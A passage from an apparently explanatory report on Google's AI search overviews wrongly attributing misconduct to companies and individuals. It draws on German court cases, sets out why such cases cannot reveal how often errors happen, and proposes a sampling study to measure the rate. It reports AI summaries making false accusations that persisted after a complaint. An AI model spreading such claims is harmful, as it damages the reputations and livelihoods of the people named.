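A court file can document an error much better than a screenshot on social media. The Munich publishers had to submit copies of the overviews and the article they cited, and Google's lawyers could challenge all of it. Sworn statements are more credible because lying in one is a crime. The Munich and Aachen cases are therefore good evidence that Google's systems can attribute one party's misconduct to another, and that the error can persist after a complaint. The American and Canadian claims are weaker evidence because no court has tested them.

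Like the health charities' examples, these cases can't show how often such errors occur. A case reaches court only if the victim finds out, can afford a lawyer and thinks the claim is worth pursuing. MacIsaac learned about the overview from a cancelled booking, and the doctor found out from a colleague. Someone whose job application fails because of a false summary may never learn why.

Researchers could estimate how often AI search summaries make false claims about companies by drawing a random sample from a business register. They would search for each company's name with the words autocomplete suggests, repeat the searches over several weeks because the answers vary, and check any accusations against court records.

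Even a very low rate of false accusations could ruin a company. If AI overviews wrongly accused one company in 100,000, a typical accuracy test would probably miss the error. But if the same overview appeared whenever someone searched for that company, most customers who checked its reputation on Google would see the accusation.
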